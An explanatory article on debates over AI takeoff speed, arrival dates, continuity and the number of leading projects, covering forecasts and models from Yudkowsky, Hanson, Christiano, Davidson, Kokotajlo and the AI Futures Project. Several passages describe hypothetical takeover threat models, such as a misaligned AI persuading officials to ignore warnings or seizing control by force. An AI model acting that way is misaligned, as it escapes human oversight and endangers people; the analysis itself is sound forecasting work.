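# Takeoff speed, timelines, continuity and the number of leaders in arguments about AI risk

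## What people mean by a slow or fast AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, along with the changes this brings to the world. People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years over whether that transition will be slow or fast, and whether a slow one would be safer. They often misunderstand each other because they use "slow" in different ways. Some have meant a long transition, and others have meant a late one, a smooth one, or one in which many companies and countries advance together.

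Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is loosely a system that does most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all such work. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves a stronger term for a system that exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Neither human-level AI nor superintelligence has a sharp threshold, because AI overtakes people in some fields years before others. An estimate of how long takeoff will last depends a good deal on which milestones the estimator picks as its start and end.

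Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A common plan is iterative alignment, in which developers build one generation of systems, then find and fix its faults before building the next. The plan works only while each generation's mistakes are survivable and consecutive generations are similar enough that fixes for one also work on the next. This is the main reason the shape of a takeoff matters to people who work on safety.

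Much of the worry about speed comes from AI that helps with AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, since design is itself intellectual work, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Later writers call the loop recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses that term broadly, for every case from people doing nearly all the research to AI doing all of it. In that sense the loop is already running, since AI helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. According to the paper, a faster loop could make each new model a bigger jump on the last, which would leave society without the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability, and could also widen the gap in ability between a leading project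 and a rival a few months behind. People debating takeoff have confused jumps between models with gaps between rivals almost from the start.

### How two pictures formed

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on safe AI, and Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed FOOM. The increase would be fast in that it would take weeks or hours, and local in that one system would pull away from everything else in the world. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

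Yudkowsky explained the mechanism with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total paid rises in a straight line, to $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows in proportion to its own size (dy/dt = m·y), so it grows exponentially. Technology so far has come from human brains that stay much the same while knowledge accumulates. An AI that rewrites its own ways of thinking uses its output to improve the system that produces it. In *Hard Takeoff*, written a day later, Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out or explode, because a gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He added that an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or other inputs, could turn slow improvement into an explosion. His example was an AI that would need fifty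 years for its next round of improvements, but speeds up by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet.

The claim that a gradual rise is improbable is weaker than it looks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out a standard model in which a system's capability A improves at a rate proportional to A raised to some power r. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, capability goes to infinity at a finite date in the model, though some limit would stop a real system first. But if r is one half, capability grows with the square of time, and any r between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stalls nor explodes. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that a 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, so the whole range that people would call gradual is narrow on a computer's scale. That works if thinking is the bottleneck, but an AI that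 has to wait for training runs or new chips would still improve on a human timescale.

Hanson used economic history to argue against a fast takeoff. In *What Core Argument?*, he estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-conquering in a week would need more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or one doubling every two or three hours. Yudkowsky replied that the figure sounded wrong for a single week, and that he pictured some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point. Hanson's deeper objection was that minds, like cities, work well because of a great many details, so no grand theory lets one builder leap past all the others. In a 2013 post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he also pointed to the three past events that sharply raised the world's growth rate, which were the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. The gains spread more equally each time. Three events are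 a thin basis for a forecast, as Hanson partly conceded by calling them a weak guide, though Yudkowsky relied just as heavily on the single jump from chimpanzees to people.

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting the gains to stay in one place was technical. AI programs of his day had such different designs that they could barely share what they had learned, let alone improvements to their own code, so each would keep the benefit of its own progress. This argument depended little on speed. Yudkowsky wrote that it would still hold if a FOOM lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that the process would still be local, and that keeping a secret for two years is hard but far from unheard of. Stretching the duration about a hundredfold, from a week to two years, did not change what they disagreed about.

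Hanson rejected the idea of a single winner, but not of rapid change, which readers who know him as the "slow takeoff" side tend to miss. He pictures AI, perhaps in the form of digital copies of human brains, entering the economy bit by bit, with many owners sharing in the progress, but the economy might come to double within months. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes a later essay in which Hanson gives the next transition roughly a decade and thinks that another, to still faster growth, might follow a year or two after it. But in Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson puts the chance that a single hand-coded AI goes without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, while Yudkowsky puts it at over 10%. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, still gave a similar scenario much less than one percent.

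Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side ten years after the debate. At the start of *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) used "fast takeoff" for a "breakthrough within a small group" and "slow takeoff" for a continuous and widely distributed acceleration. Each label therefore combined two things, whether progress jumps and how many people share in it. The formal test he went on to propose uses a different criterion, the order in which world output goes through doublings of different lengths. Christiano agreed with Hanson that weaker AI would transform the economy well before anything superhuman appeared, and with Yudkowsky that an intelligence explosion was very likely. Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

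Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a forum post written seven years after Christiano's, recalls having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. People who used the term meant a smooth takeoff, which might well take less time. Raemon feared that policymakers who picked up the term would confuse smoothness with timelines, the usual word for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander also argues that a continuous takeoff can be fast, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

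### One word, many questions

In 2020 Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, collected about a dozen definitions of takeoff then in use. Bostrom defines takeoff speed by duration, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Barnett's own term, continuous takeoff, describes progress that stays close to what past trends would predict, however long it takes. Sotala distinguishes individual takeoff, in which one system pulls ahead of the rest, from collective takeoff, in which many advance together. Tobias Baumann proposed measuring how quickly autonomous AI's share of economic activity rises, with time counted in years or in units of economic growth or social change.

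Other entries in Barnett's list have little to do with speed. Eric Drexler, an engineer who expects AI to develop as a large collection of specialised services, describes a world in which research as a whole improves itself but no single system does. The "event horizon" view holds that past some point nobody's models of the future work, which is a claim about prediction. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the belief that economic growth never becomes very rapid, which is compatible with superintelligence arriving.

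The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, ran a summary of the list that reduced the definitions to three axes: whether one project outruns the rest, how much clock time the takeoff takes, and whether economic growth follows its old trend. This makes the definitions easier to organize, but it leaves out when the takeoff begins and whether the leading project has any time to spare for safety.

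The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* is instead organized by person. Its columns cover whether AI changes the world a great deal before it reaches some critical level of ability, whether an intelligence explosion follows, whether development contains a discontinuity, and whether a single project gains a decisive strategic advantage. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to take control of the world.

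| Scenario | Large changes beforehand? | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | Single winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler | Yes | No? | No | No? |

Yudkowsky and Christiano give opposite answers in three of the four columns, and anyone who knew only those two would suppose that the answers come as a set: early changes in the economy, smooth progress and many winners on one side, and a quiet world, a sudden jump and one winner on the other. The row for Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, breaks up both sets. He combines smooth progress with a single winner, on the ground that when progress is rapid a modest lead may be enough. (A note on the wiki concedes that Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind and that his row needs splitting.)

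The wiki also calls this combination a little weird, because a project strong enough to dominate the world could probably bring about a discontinuity soon afterwards. Part of the oddity comes from the column heading, which defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, so the definition already includes a single leader. If the word means only a jump in capability well above what past progress would predict, most of the oddity disappears, because one project can stay far ahead while every project improves without such a jump.

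Hanson's "No?" also depends on what the terms mean. A note to the table quotes him saying he never disputed that an economy built on AI would grow faster than today's. He disputed how fast one AI system would grow relative to the rest of the world. On that reading, it is hard to say where he and Christiano differ, and the wiki's notes don't resolve this.

The wiki's table has no column for clock time, on the grounds that the real disagreement is about something else. That seems right for Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008, since the two-year FOOM changed little in their disagreement. But it is a poor guide for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because dates and durations are what a government can most directly try to change.

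People who think a slower takeoff is safer expect it to expose faults while AI is still weak enough to correct, and to give governments time to respond. Their opponents expect it to let more projects reach the frontier of AI development and compete, each taking less care. Some also argue that a takeoff that is "slow" in the sense of being smooth brings powerful AI sooner.

These claims rest on five variables, including the number of leaders and slack. The number of leaders ranges from unipolar, where one project is far ahead of all others, to multipolar, where several have comparable power. The lead is how far the first project is ahead of the second in calendar time, and slack is the part of that lead the first project is able and willing to use for safety instead of speed. A project that is six months ahead but unwilling to use any of that time for safety has no slack.

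| Variable | Unit of measurement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Calendar time between two stated milestones | How long does the takeoff last? |
| Arrival date | Calendar date | When does AI first reach a stated level? |
| Discontinuity | Years of past progress | How far does a jump in capability exceed what earlier progress would predict? |
| Number of leaders | Count of projects of comparable power at the front | Is one project far ahead, or are several close together? |
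| Slack | Calendar time, as part of the lead | How much of its lead can and will the first project spend on safety? |

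## How long the transition lasts

A forecast of how long the transition will last means little unless the forecaster specifies when it starts and ends. Bostrom measures from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Most recent forecasts fall between a few months and ten years, and nearly all of that range is moderate on his scale, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or more. Yet a government could do little more than call an emergency summit in three months, whereas in ten years it could set up a regulator and train its staff.

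AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. The end point is as hard to define as the start. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI that outdoes the best programmers appears in 2027 and superintelligence follows within months, but in one of the two endings AI takes over the world only in 2030. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in episode *50* (2026) of the AI safety podcast AXRP that the AIs spend 2028 and 2029 on an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots, until they no longer need people to run anything. The takeoff therefore lasts less than a year if it ends at superintelligence and about three years if it ends at the takeover. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, so people have only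 the shorter period in which to intervene.

In the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures the transition from when AI could readily take over 20% of all cognitive tasks to when it could readily take over 100%. He weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if firms would find it profitable to adapt their software and routines, and could finish doing so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AIs in place of everyone who does the task. An AI able to do half the world's office work would automate almost nothing if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

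Even with definitions this careful, the estimated length of the transition depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson gave a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to 100% in less than a year, a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. When he counted only the tasks in AI research and development, the chances fell to about 10%, 30% and 70%. He expected AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy, so it would reach 20% of research tasks earlier, when progress was slower. For the interval closest to Bostrom's, from human level to superintelligence, his best guess was less than a year. All these figures are one person's estimates and rely on a single framework.

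### World output as a measure

Christiano measures takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by AI's abilities. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a slow takeoff because he thinks AI able to raise annual growth to about 50% will probably arrive years before AI able to raise it to 100%.

A small calculation shows what the test picks up. Suppose that people produce 1 unit of output a year and never produce more. AI output, a, is a perfect substitute for theirs, so total output is 1 + a, and AI output multiplies by r every year. Total output will double over the coming year when 1 + ra = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1/(r − 2). (If r is 2 or less, the total never quite doubles within a year.)

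With r = 3, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches 1, the same as human output. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81, so total output has grown from 1.01 to 2, slightly less than a doubling. With r = 10, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is 0.125. Total output has grown by an eighth in the previous four years, and it then doubles from 1.125 to 2.25 in one year.

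| Yearly multiple of AI output (r) | AI output at the start of the first one-year doubling | Growth in total output over the four years before | Takeoff on Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 185% | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | Borderline |
| 5 | 0.33 | 33% | Fast |
| 10 | 0.125 | 12.5% | Fast |

AI output follows a smooth exponential in every row. At r = 10, AI is too small a part of the economy to show up in the total until the last year. The test is also a poor guide to duration. A path with r = 2.9 counts as slow on the test and one with r = 3.1 counts as fast, but AI output takes 8.7 years to climb from a hundredth of human output to a hundred times human output on the first path and 8.1 years on the second. The border between slow and fast also shifts with small changes in the assumptions. If human output grows by 3% a year, the border moves from just under r = 3 to about r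 = 3.2.

Christiano used this model in reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post arguing that AI might barely affect output until it is close to transforming the world. He raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by the test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though he put almost all of it on worlds near the border between fast and slow. He thought the real economy would be slower than the model for several reasons. People and AI will produce more together than they would separately, which raises output early. Chips, laboratories and other capital will grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. And much of the recent growth in AI has come from rising investment, which cannot keep multiplying once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

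Other considerations made Christiano expect a faster takeoff. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress would speed up once that labour matched millions of workers, long before it matched the billions in the whole economy. The test was meant to settle whether takeoff would be fast or slow, but he concluded that some reasonable ways of valuing output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on the value assigned to AI research.

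Recent AI revenue growth is fast enough to imply a fast takeoff in the simple model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the revenue of frontier AI companies at around $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year. If AI output kept growing at that rate in the simple model, the world economy would grow by only 47% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. In a mid-2026 update, the project's median estimate of the leading company's current growth was five- to sevenfold a year. But revenue is a rough measure of output, and the project notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The takeoff could still be slow if growth drops below threefold a year while AI is a small part of the economy.

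Davidson also uses a graded version of the test, dividing each doubling time of world output by the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of roughly 2 to 3, and the five since then have all had ratios below 2. The ratio may have exceeded 4 around the rise of farming, so a fast takeoff in this sense might have one precedent.

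### Power before growth

All of these measures are useful only if output responds to AI in time, which Kokotajlo (2020) doubts in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the date that matters for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and follow after different delays.

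AI can speed up the whole economy only if it replaces a great many workers, so it must cost less than they do, and firms must design products, test them and build factories. But a single very capable system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with bad goals might not even need that much power, if it could persuade officials to go on ignoring the few researchers who warn about it. Kokotajlo also describes a cold war in which superpowers keep their best AI off the market, so that growth stays ordinary while the balance of power changes. In the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky mainly expects, annual growth stays at around 5% until AI suddenly kills everyone.

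Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. When a critic in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested that growth was already high by historical standards, Kokotajlo answered that he had picked 1700 because growth was only then starting to take off, and the point of no return had already passed. The example shows that power can shift well before output does, but the conquests he has in mind took about two centuries, and one case can't show how often this happens.

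In the discussion, Barnett added a finding from economics that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because companies will develop AI products far more quickly than past products and can put each generation to work months or years before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return could come years after growth takes off. His argument is strongest as a warning against treating normal growth figures as a sign that there is plenty of time left.

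Davidson reached a similar view by separating how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level (capability takeoff) from how quickly its effects on the world grow (impact takeoff). He thinks impact takeoff probably matters more but is harder to forecast. If AI stayed under human control, he expected its actual use to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, compared with about three years for the matching growth in its abilities. Regulation, caution and slow adoption would account for the difference. But impact takeoff could also be faster than capability takeoff if, in an extreme case, rules kept AI out of the economy until a misaligned system took control by force.

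Limits on physical capital could also keep a takeoff from showing up in economic statistics. In Davidson's growth model, if the world's technology and its stock of machines and buildings stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might then come far short of doubling output. For this reason the *Takeoff speeds report* relies mostly on measures of capability, and Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous abilities do.

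### Whether a smoother takeoff is a quicker one

Christiano also wrote in his 2018 essay that "slower takeoff means faster progress". He was comparing worlds that reach superintelligence at the same time. In the slow-takeoff world, weaker AI has already changed the economy a great deal, so AI is further along at any earlier date. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He argued that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be further from today, and that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable depends on the same beliefs about how intelligence scales. On the graph he thought correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaks later.

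Both statements can be true, because Christiano counts back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counts forward from the present. The phrase makes the two easy to confuse, though.

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Raemon also weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time, because each generation of AI helps build the next. Developers in a sharp takeoff go without that help for most of the way, since they don't seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end.

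Suppose that human-level AI is ten units of research away, superintelligence is ten units beyond that, and people working alone complete one unit a year. In the sharp case, AI gives no help until it reaches human level, and then the pace jumps to twenty units a year. Human-level AI takes ten years and superintelligence another six months. In the smooth case, AI doubles the pace halfway to human level. The pace rises to five units a year at human level and to ten halfway from there to superintelligence. Human-level AI takes seven and a half years and superintelligence another year and a half.

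Superintelligence arrives after nine years in the smooth world and after ten and a half in the sharp world, as Raemon would expect. But the takeoff from human level lasts three times as long in the smooth world. Early help from AI mostly shortens the wait before takeoff. Whether the takeoff is also shorter depends on how strong that help is after AI reaches human level. Davidson describes the same trade-off when he writes that a faster takeoff means more time until human-level AI.

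He adds that Raemon's argument also requires the amount of work to stay the same. If the sharp takeoff comes from an insight that makes much of the remaining research unnecessary, it can be shorter by both measures. In the example, an insight at the end of year five that removed the second half of the work towards human level would bring superintelligence after five and a half years. Raemon's claim is therefore reasonable for the time from today to superintelligence if the two worlds face equally hard problems, but it does not establish that smooth takeoffs are shorter.

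### Estimates since 2023

Davidson's three-year median is now mostly of historical interest. It was based on a guess that training human-level AI with 2020 methods would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations. When he tried 10^31 instead, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from 25% to about 40%, and the chance of one shorter than three years from 50% to about 70%. The AI Futures Project notes that computing power and algorithms have both since improved faster than his model assumed.

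That group's own model measures the time from an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire programming staff, to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025 Lifland gave this interval a 30% chance of lasting less than a year and a 60% chance of lasting less than three. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and in the wider economy.

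The new model produces slower takeoffs than the one behind *AI 2027*, largely because of how it treats research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the research, better taste speeds up the work that improves taste further, but new ideas also become harder to find. Each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before. In the *AI 2027* model, b was about 0.7, so ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, if only taste improves, b is 1.2 and ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first.

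The forecasters are far from sure whether the true value is above or below 1, and in 38% of their simulations each doubling still takes less time than the last. The new model also includes growth in computing power, which makes its takeoffs faster than they would be with taste alone.

In an August 2026 episode of AXRP, Lifland gave a median of about two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. Lifland's median time from automated coder to AI that matches top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks was about 1.25 years, though the median dates for those two milestones are three years apart.

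The two figures are compatible, because the gap between two medians need not equal the median gap. For example, there could be three equally likely futures. In the first, the automated coder arrives in 2028 and expert-level AI in 2029. In the second, they arrive in 2032 and 2042, and in the third, in 2036 and 2037. The median dates are 2032 and 2037, five years apart, but the median gap is one year. Subtracting one published median date from another can therefore make a takeoff look several times too long.

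The mid-2026 update included changes that lengthen the estimated takeoff and one that shortens it. The AI Futures Project began to simulate the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better software, which makes very short takeoffs less likely. One of the three forecasters also set a minimum of six months from automated coder to expert-level AI in a quarter of the simulations, because some steps might not go faster with more labour. The same forecaster capped the length of takeoff in many other simulations, reasoning that AI's work on hardware would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

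In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden put the chance that software improvements alone compress at least three years of AI progress into a year or less at about 60%, and into four months or less at about 40%. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% for a year or less and 10% for four months or less. If software has supplied half of recent progress, it would have to improve six times as fast as now to deliver three years' worth in one year without more computing power. Using these odds to estimate how long the transition lasts also requires a guess about how much progress separates human-level AI from superintelligence. One commenter objected that the paper does too little to stress how crude its estimates are. The same caution applies to the other forecasts, because their makers chose many of the important inputs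 by judgement.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows. In the scenario it recommends, *AI 2040* (2026), the American and Chinese governments instead delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. If human-level AI, the start of the takeoff, still arrived around 2030, the delay would lengthen the takeoff by nearly the whole decade. If governments also held back human-level AI until the late 2030s, the takeoff might be no longer than before.

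## When the transition begins

A takeoff that lasts two years could begin in 2027 or in 2047. Forecasts of the arrival date are hard to compare unless the forecasters mean the same level of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people may mean when they give a timeline. They include the first AI with some particular ability, AI taking over AI research, the first effects on the physical world and the point of no return. Two people could agree on all of these dates and still seem to disagree by ten years because they are forecasting different events.

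Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, treated AGI's arrival date and takeoff speed as separate questions in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI might come soon or late, and the step from the first AGI to far more powerful successors might be fast or slow. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

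| | Takeoff lasts six months | Takeoff lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI at the start of 2028 | Superintelligence in mid-2028 | Superintelligence in 2038 (Altman's preference) |
| Human-level AI at the start of 2045 | Superintelligence in mid-2045 | Superintelligence in 2055 |

Altman thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. He also expected an early AGI to have a smaller overhang of computing power to exploit, which would make takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and society more time to adapt. But he thought the final stages of the transition would go quickly even if it started slowly.

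### The case for starting early

The fullest statement of this argument is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two writers outside OpenAI. They tried to present OpenAI's position as charitably as they could, though neither fully accepted it.

They start from the usual claim that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer because it lets governments and safety researchers keep up. They add that developers will probably use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and that this works better when the two generations are close in ability. OpenAI had similarly argued for releasing systems gradually, so that people could learn from them while the stakes were fairly low. Altman still held this view in August 2026. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of a long interview, he argued that developers make AI safer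 by releasing it, reporting incidents and correcting faults, more than by trying to foresee everything in a laboratory.

On this view, a slow takeoff probably lets more developers build powerful models, but an early start would partly offset this because the leaders would still be the Western companies of 2023.

They also claim that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AI comes soon. In 2023 there were few frontier developers, all of them Western, and most said they took the risks seriously. Training also needed so much computing power that outsiders could easily tell who was doing it. Later, more companies might catch up or split off from existing ones, and some of them might be less careful. The supply of computing power might also jump because of better chips, much more investment, or a ban on large training runs that let unused chips pile up.

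They also argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Legislators often act only after a problem has appeared, and people learn to live with a technology by using it. If all this is right, a leading developer might do well to use up the available overhang now, even though that brings AGI closer.

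The writers concede that a late takeoff that was just as slow would be safer still, because people would have as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. Their case for starting early therefore requires that an early start makes the takeoff slower, and by enough to make up for the lost years. It also requires that people can survive an early, slow takeoff at all. The writers say they understand this part of the case least, because it depends on how hard alignment is.

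### What counts as an overhang

Readers of Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* disagreed about what he meant by overhang. One commenter on a discussion page took it to mean computing power that builds up while nobody is working on AGI. On this reading, if developers stopped for ten years, chips might improve so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop when work resumed. A company with a large data centre could then run an enormous number of copies at once.

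Another reader had always used "overhang" to mean the gap between what developers spend on computing and what they could spend if they tried. In that sense, there is an overhang if a new algorithm could produce AGI before companies reach the limit of their budgets, and early arrival makes it larger because companies could still spend much more. The same reader suggested that Altman might instead mean the gap between the computing power used to build the first AGI and the smaller amount a better design would need, and thought early arrival clearly made this gap smaller. That seems plausible, since an early project has fewer chips for a better design to use, but its first design may also be cruder and leave more to improve.

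A more useful distinction from the same exchange is between two meanings of a "ten-year timeline". One is ten years of steady research that ends in AGI. The other is ten years without research, followed by a quick project that uses everything the chip industry has built in the meantime. Only the second leaves a large stock of computing power that no AGI project has tried to use. Altman's argument is therefore much stronger against stopping research and restarting it later than against a world where AGI comes late because it is hard to build.

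The size of the overhang after a pause depends on what investors do. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the forum user wolajacy argues that AI progress comes from growing investment and from Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper computing. Wolajacy thinks the investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Wolajacy sees this as a reason to press ahead, since superintelligence might otherwise never be built. But the same prediction weakens Altman's worry, because if a pause ended the investment boom, far fewer unused chips would have accumulated by the end of the pause.

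### Trading early months for later ones

A commenter on the post roughly estimated the trade-off, guessing that better algorithms matter about as much as Moore's law. On that assumption, if developers stopped improving AI for six months while chipmakers carried on, half of the usual progress would still happen, and developers could use it as soon as they restarted. They would gain six months at the present level of AI and lose three months at a higher level.

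If each later month is worth v months now, the pause gains 6 present months and loses the equivalent of 3v, so it is worthwhile as long as v is below 2. That threshold depends on how much of the usual progress continues during the pause.

| Share of progress that continues during a six-month pause | Later months lost | Pause is worthwhile if a later month is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.5 | 4 months now |
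| One half | 3 | 2 months now |
| Three quarters | 4.5 | 1.33 months now |

The table assumes that developers catch up all at once and that the lost months all fall within the takeoff. If a pause came ten years before takeoff, developers would do much of their catching up before takeoff started, and the loss would be smaller. The commenter also raised a drawback that the table leaves out. Developers who skip some algorithmic research will know less about AI when it reaches dangerous levels, and some of what they missed would have helped with safety.

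Christiano had used the same arithmetic to discuss speeding AI up. If the world loses a year now and gains half a year later, and later years are twice as valuable, the loss and the gain are equal. He thought most safety work so far was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe, although he thought the average difference was smaller. If later time is worth ten times as much as present time (v = 10), a six-month pause that took three months from the later period would lose five times as much as it gained.

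Yet Christiano thought faster progress had probably done more harm than good from around GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, onwards. He did think the world would have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 ten years earlier, because researchers would have made the easy gains sooner, later progress would have been slower, and people would have had longer to respond. One reason the effect of hurrying could change is that the months given up become more valuable as takeoff approaches. In 2010 safety researchers had almost nothing relevant to study. In late 2026 they can experiment on systems that already do a good deal of AI research, so a month gained now may be worth nearly as much as a month gained next year.

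### Whether an early start causes a slow takeoff

One objection in the comments was that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Its speed depends mostly on the technology, and a company like OpenAI has more influence over when AGI arrives than over what happens afterwards. If the company develops AGI sooner and the takeoff is fast anyway, it has given up years of preparation and gained nothing.

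Another commenter defended acceleration with two imaginary worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. With these figures, a company should accelerate even if it puts the probability of the second world at only 3%. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on the jump from 5% to 50%, which the commenter made up for the example.

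Assuming a fixed end date can make the link between an earlier start and a longer takeoff look stronger than it is. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in 2040, a takeoff that began in 2030 would last ten years and one that began in 2038 would last two. But a participant in the discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out that there is no fixed end date. Anything that brings the start forward may also bring the end forward, so the takeoff could start sooner without lasting longer.

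Altman expects takeoff to be faster if AI arrives later, but *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from the research group Forethought, predicts that it would be slower. AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. It will probably take over the faster of these processes first, so an intelligence explosion in 2027 would come mostly from better software and move quickly. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, human-level AI will arrive later and further progress will be slower too.

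Altman and Forethought could both be right. Forethought's difficulty argument concerns what people should expect if they learn that AGI is far off. If every step in AI research turned out to be twice as hard as expected, AGI would come later and the takeoff would last longer. Altman was arguing about what happens if people put AGI off deliberately. A developer that waited ten years would not make the research any harder, and the chips built in the meantime might make its takeoff faster.

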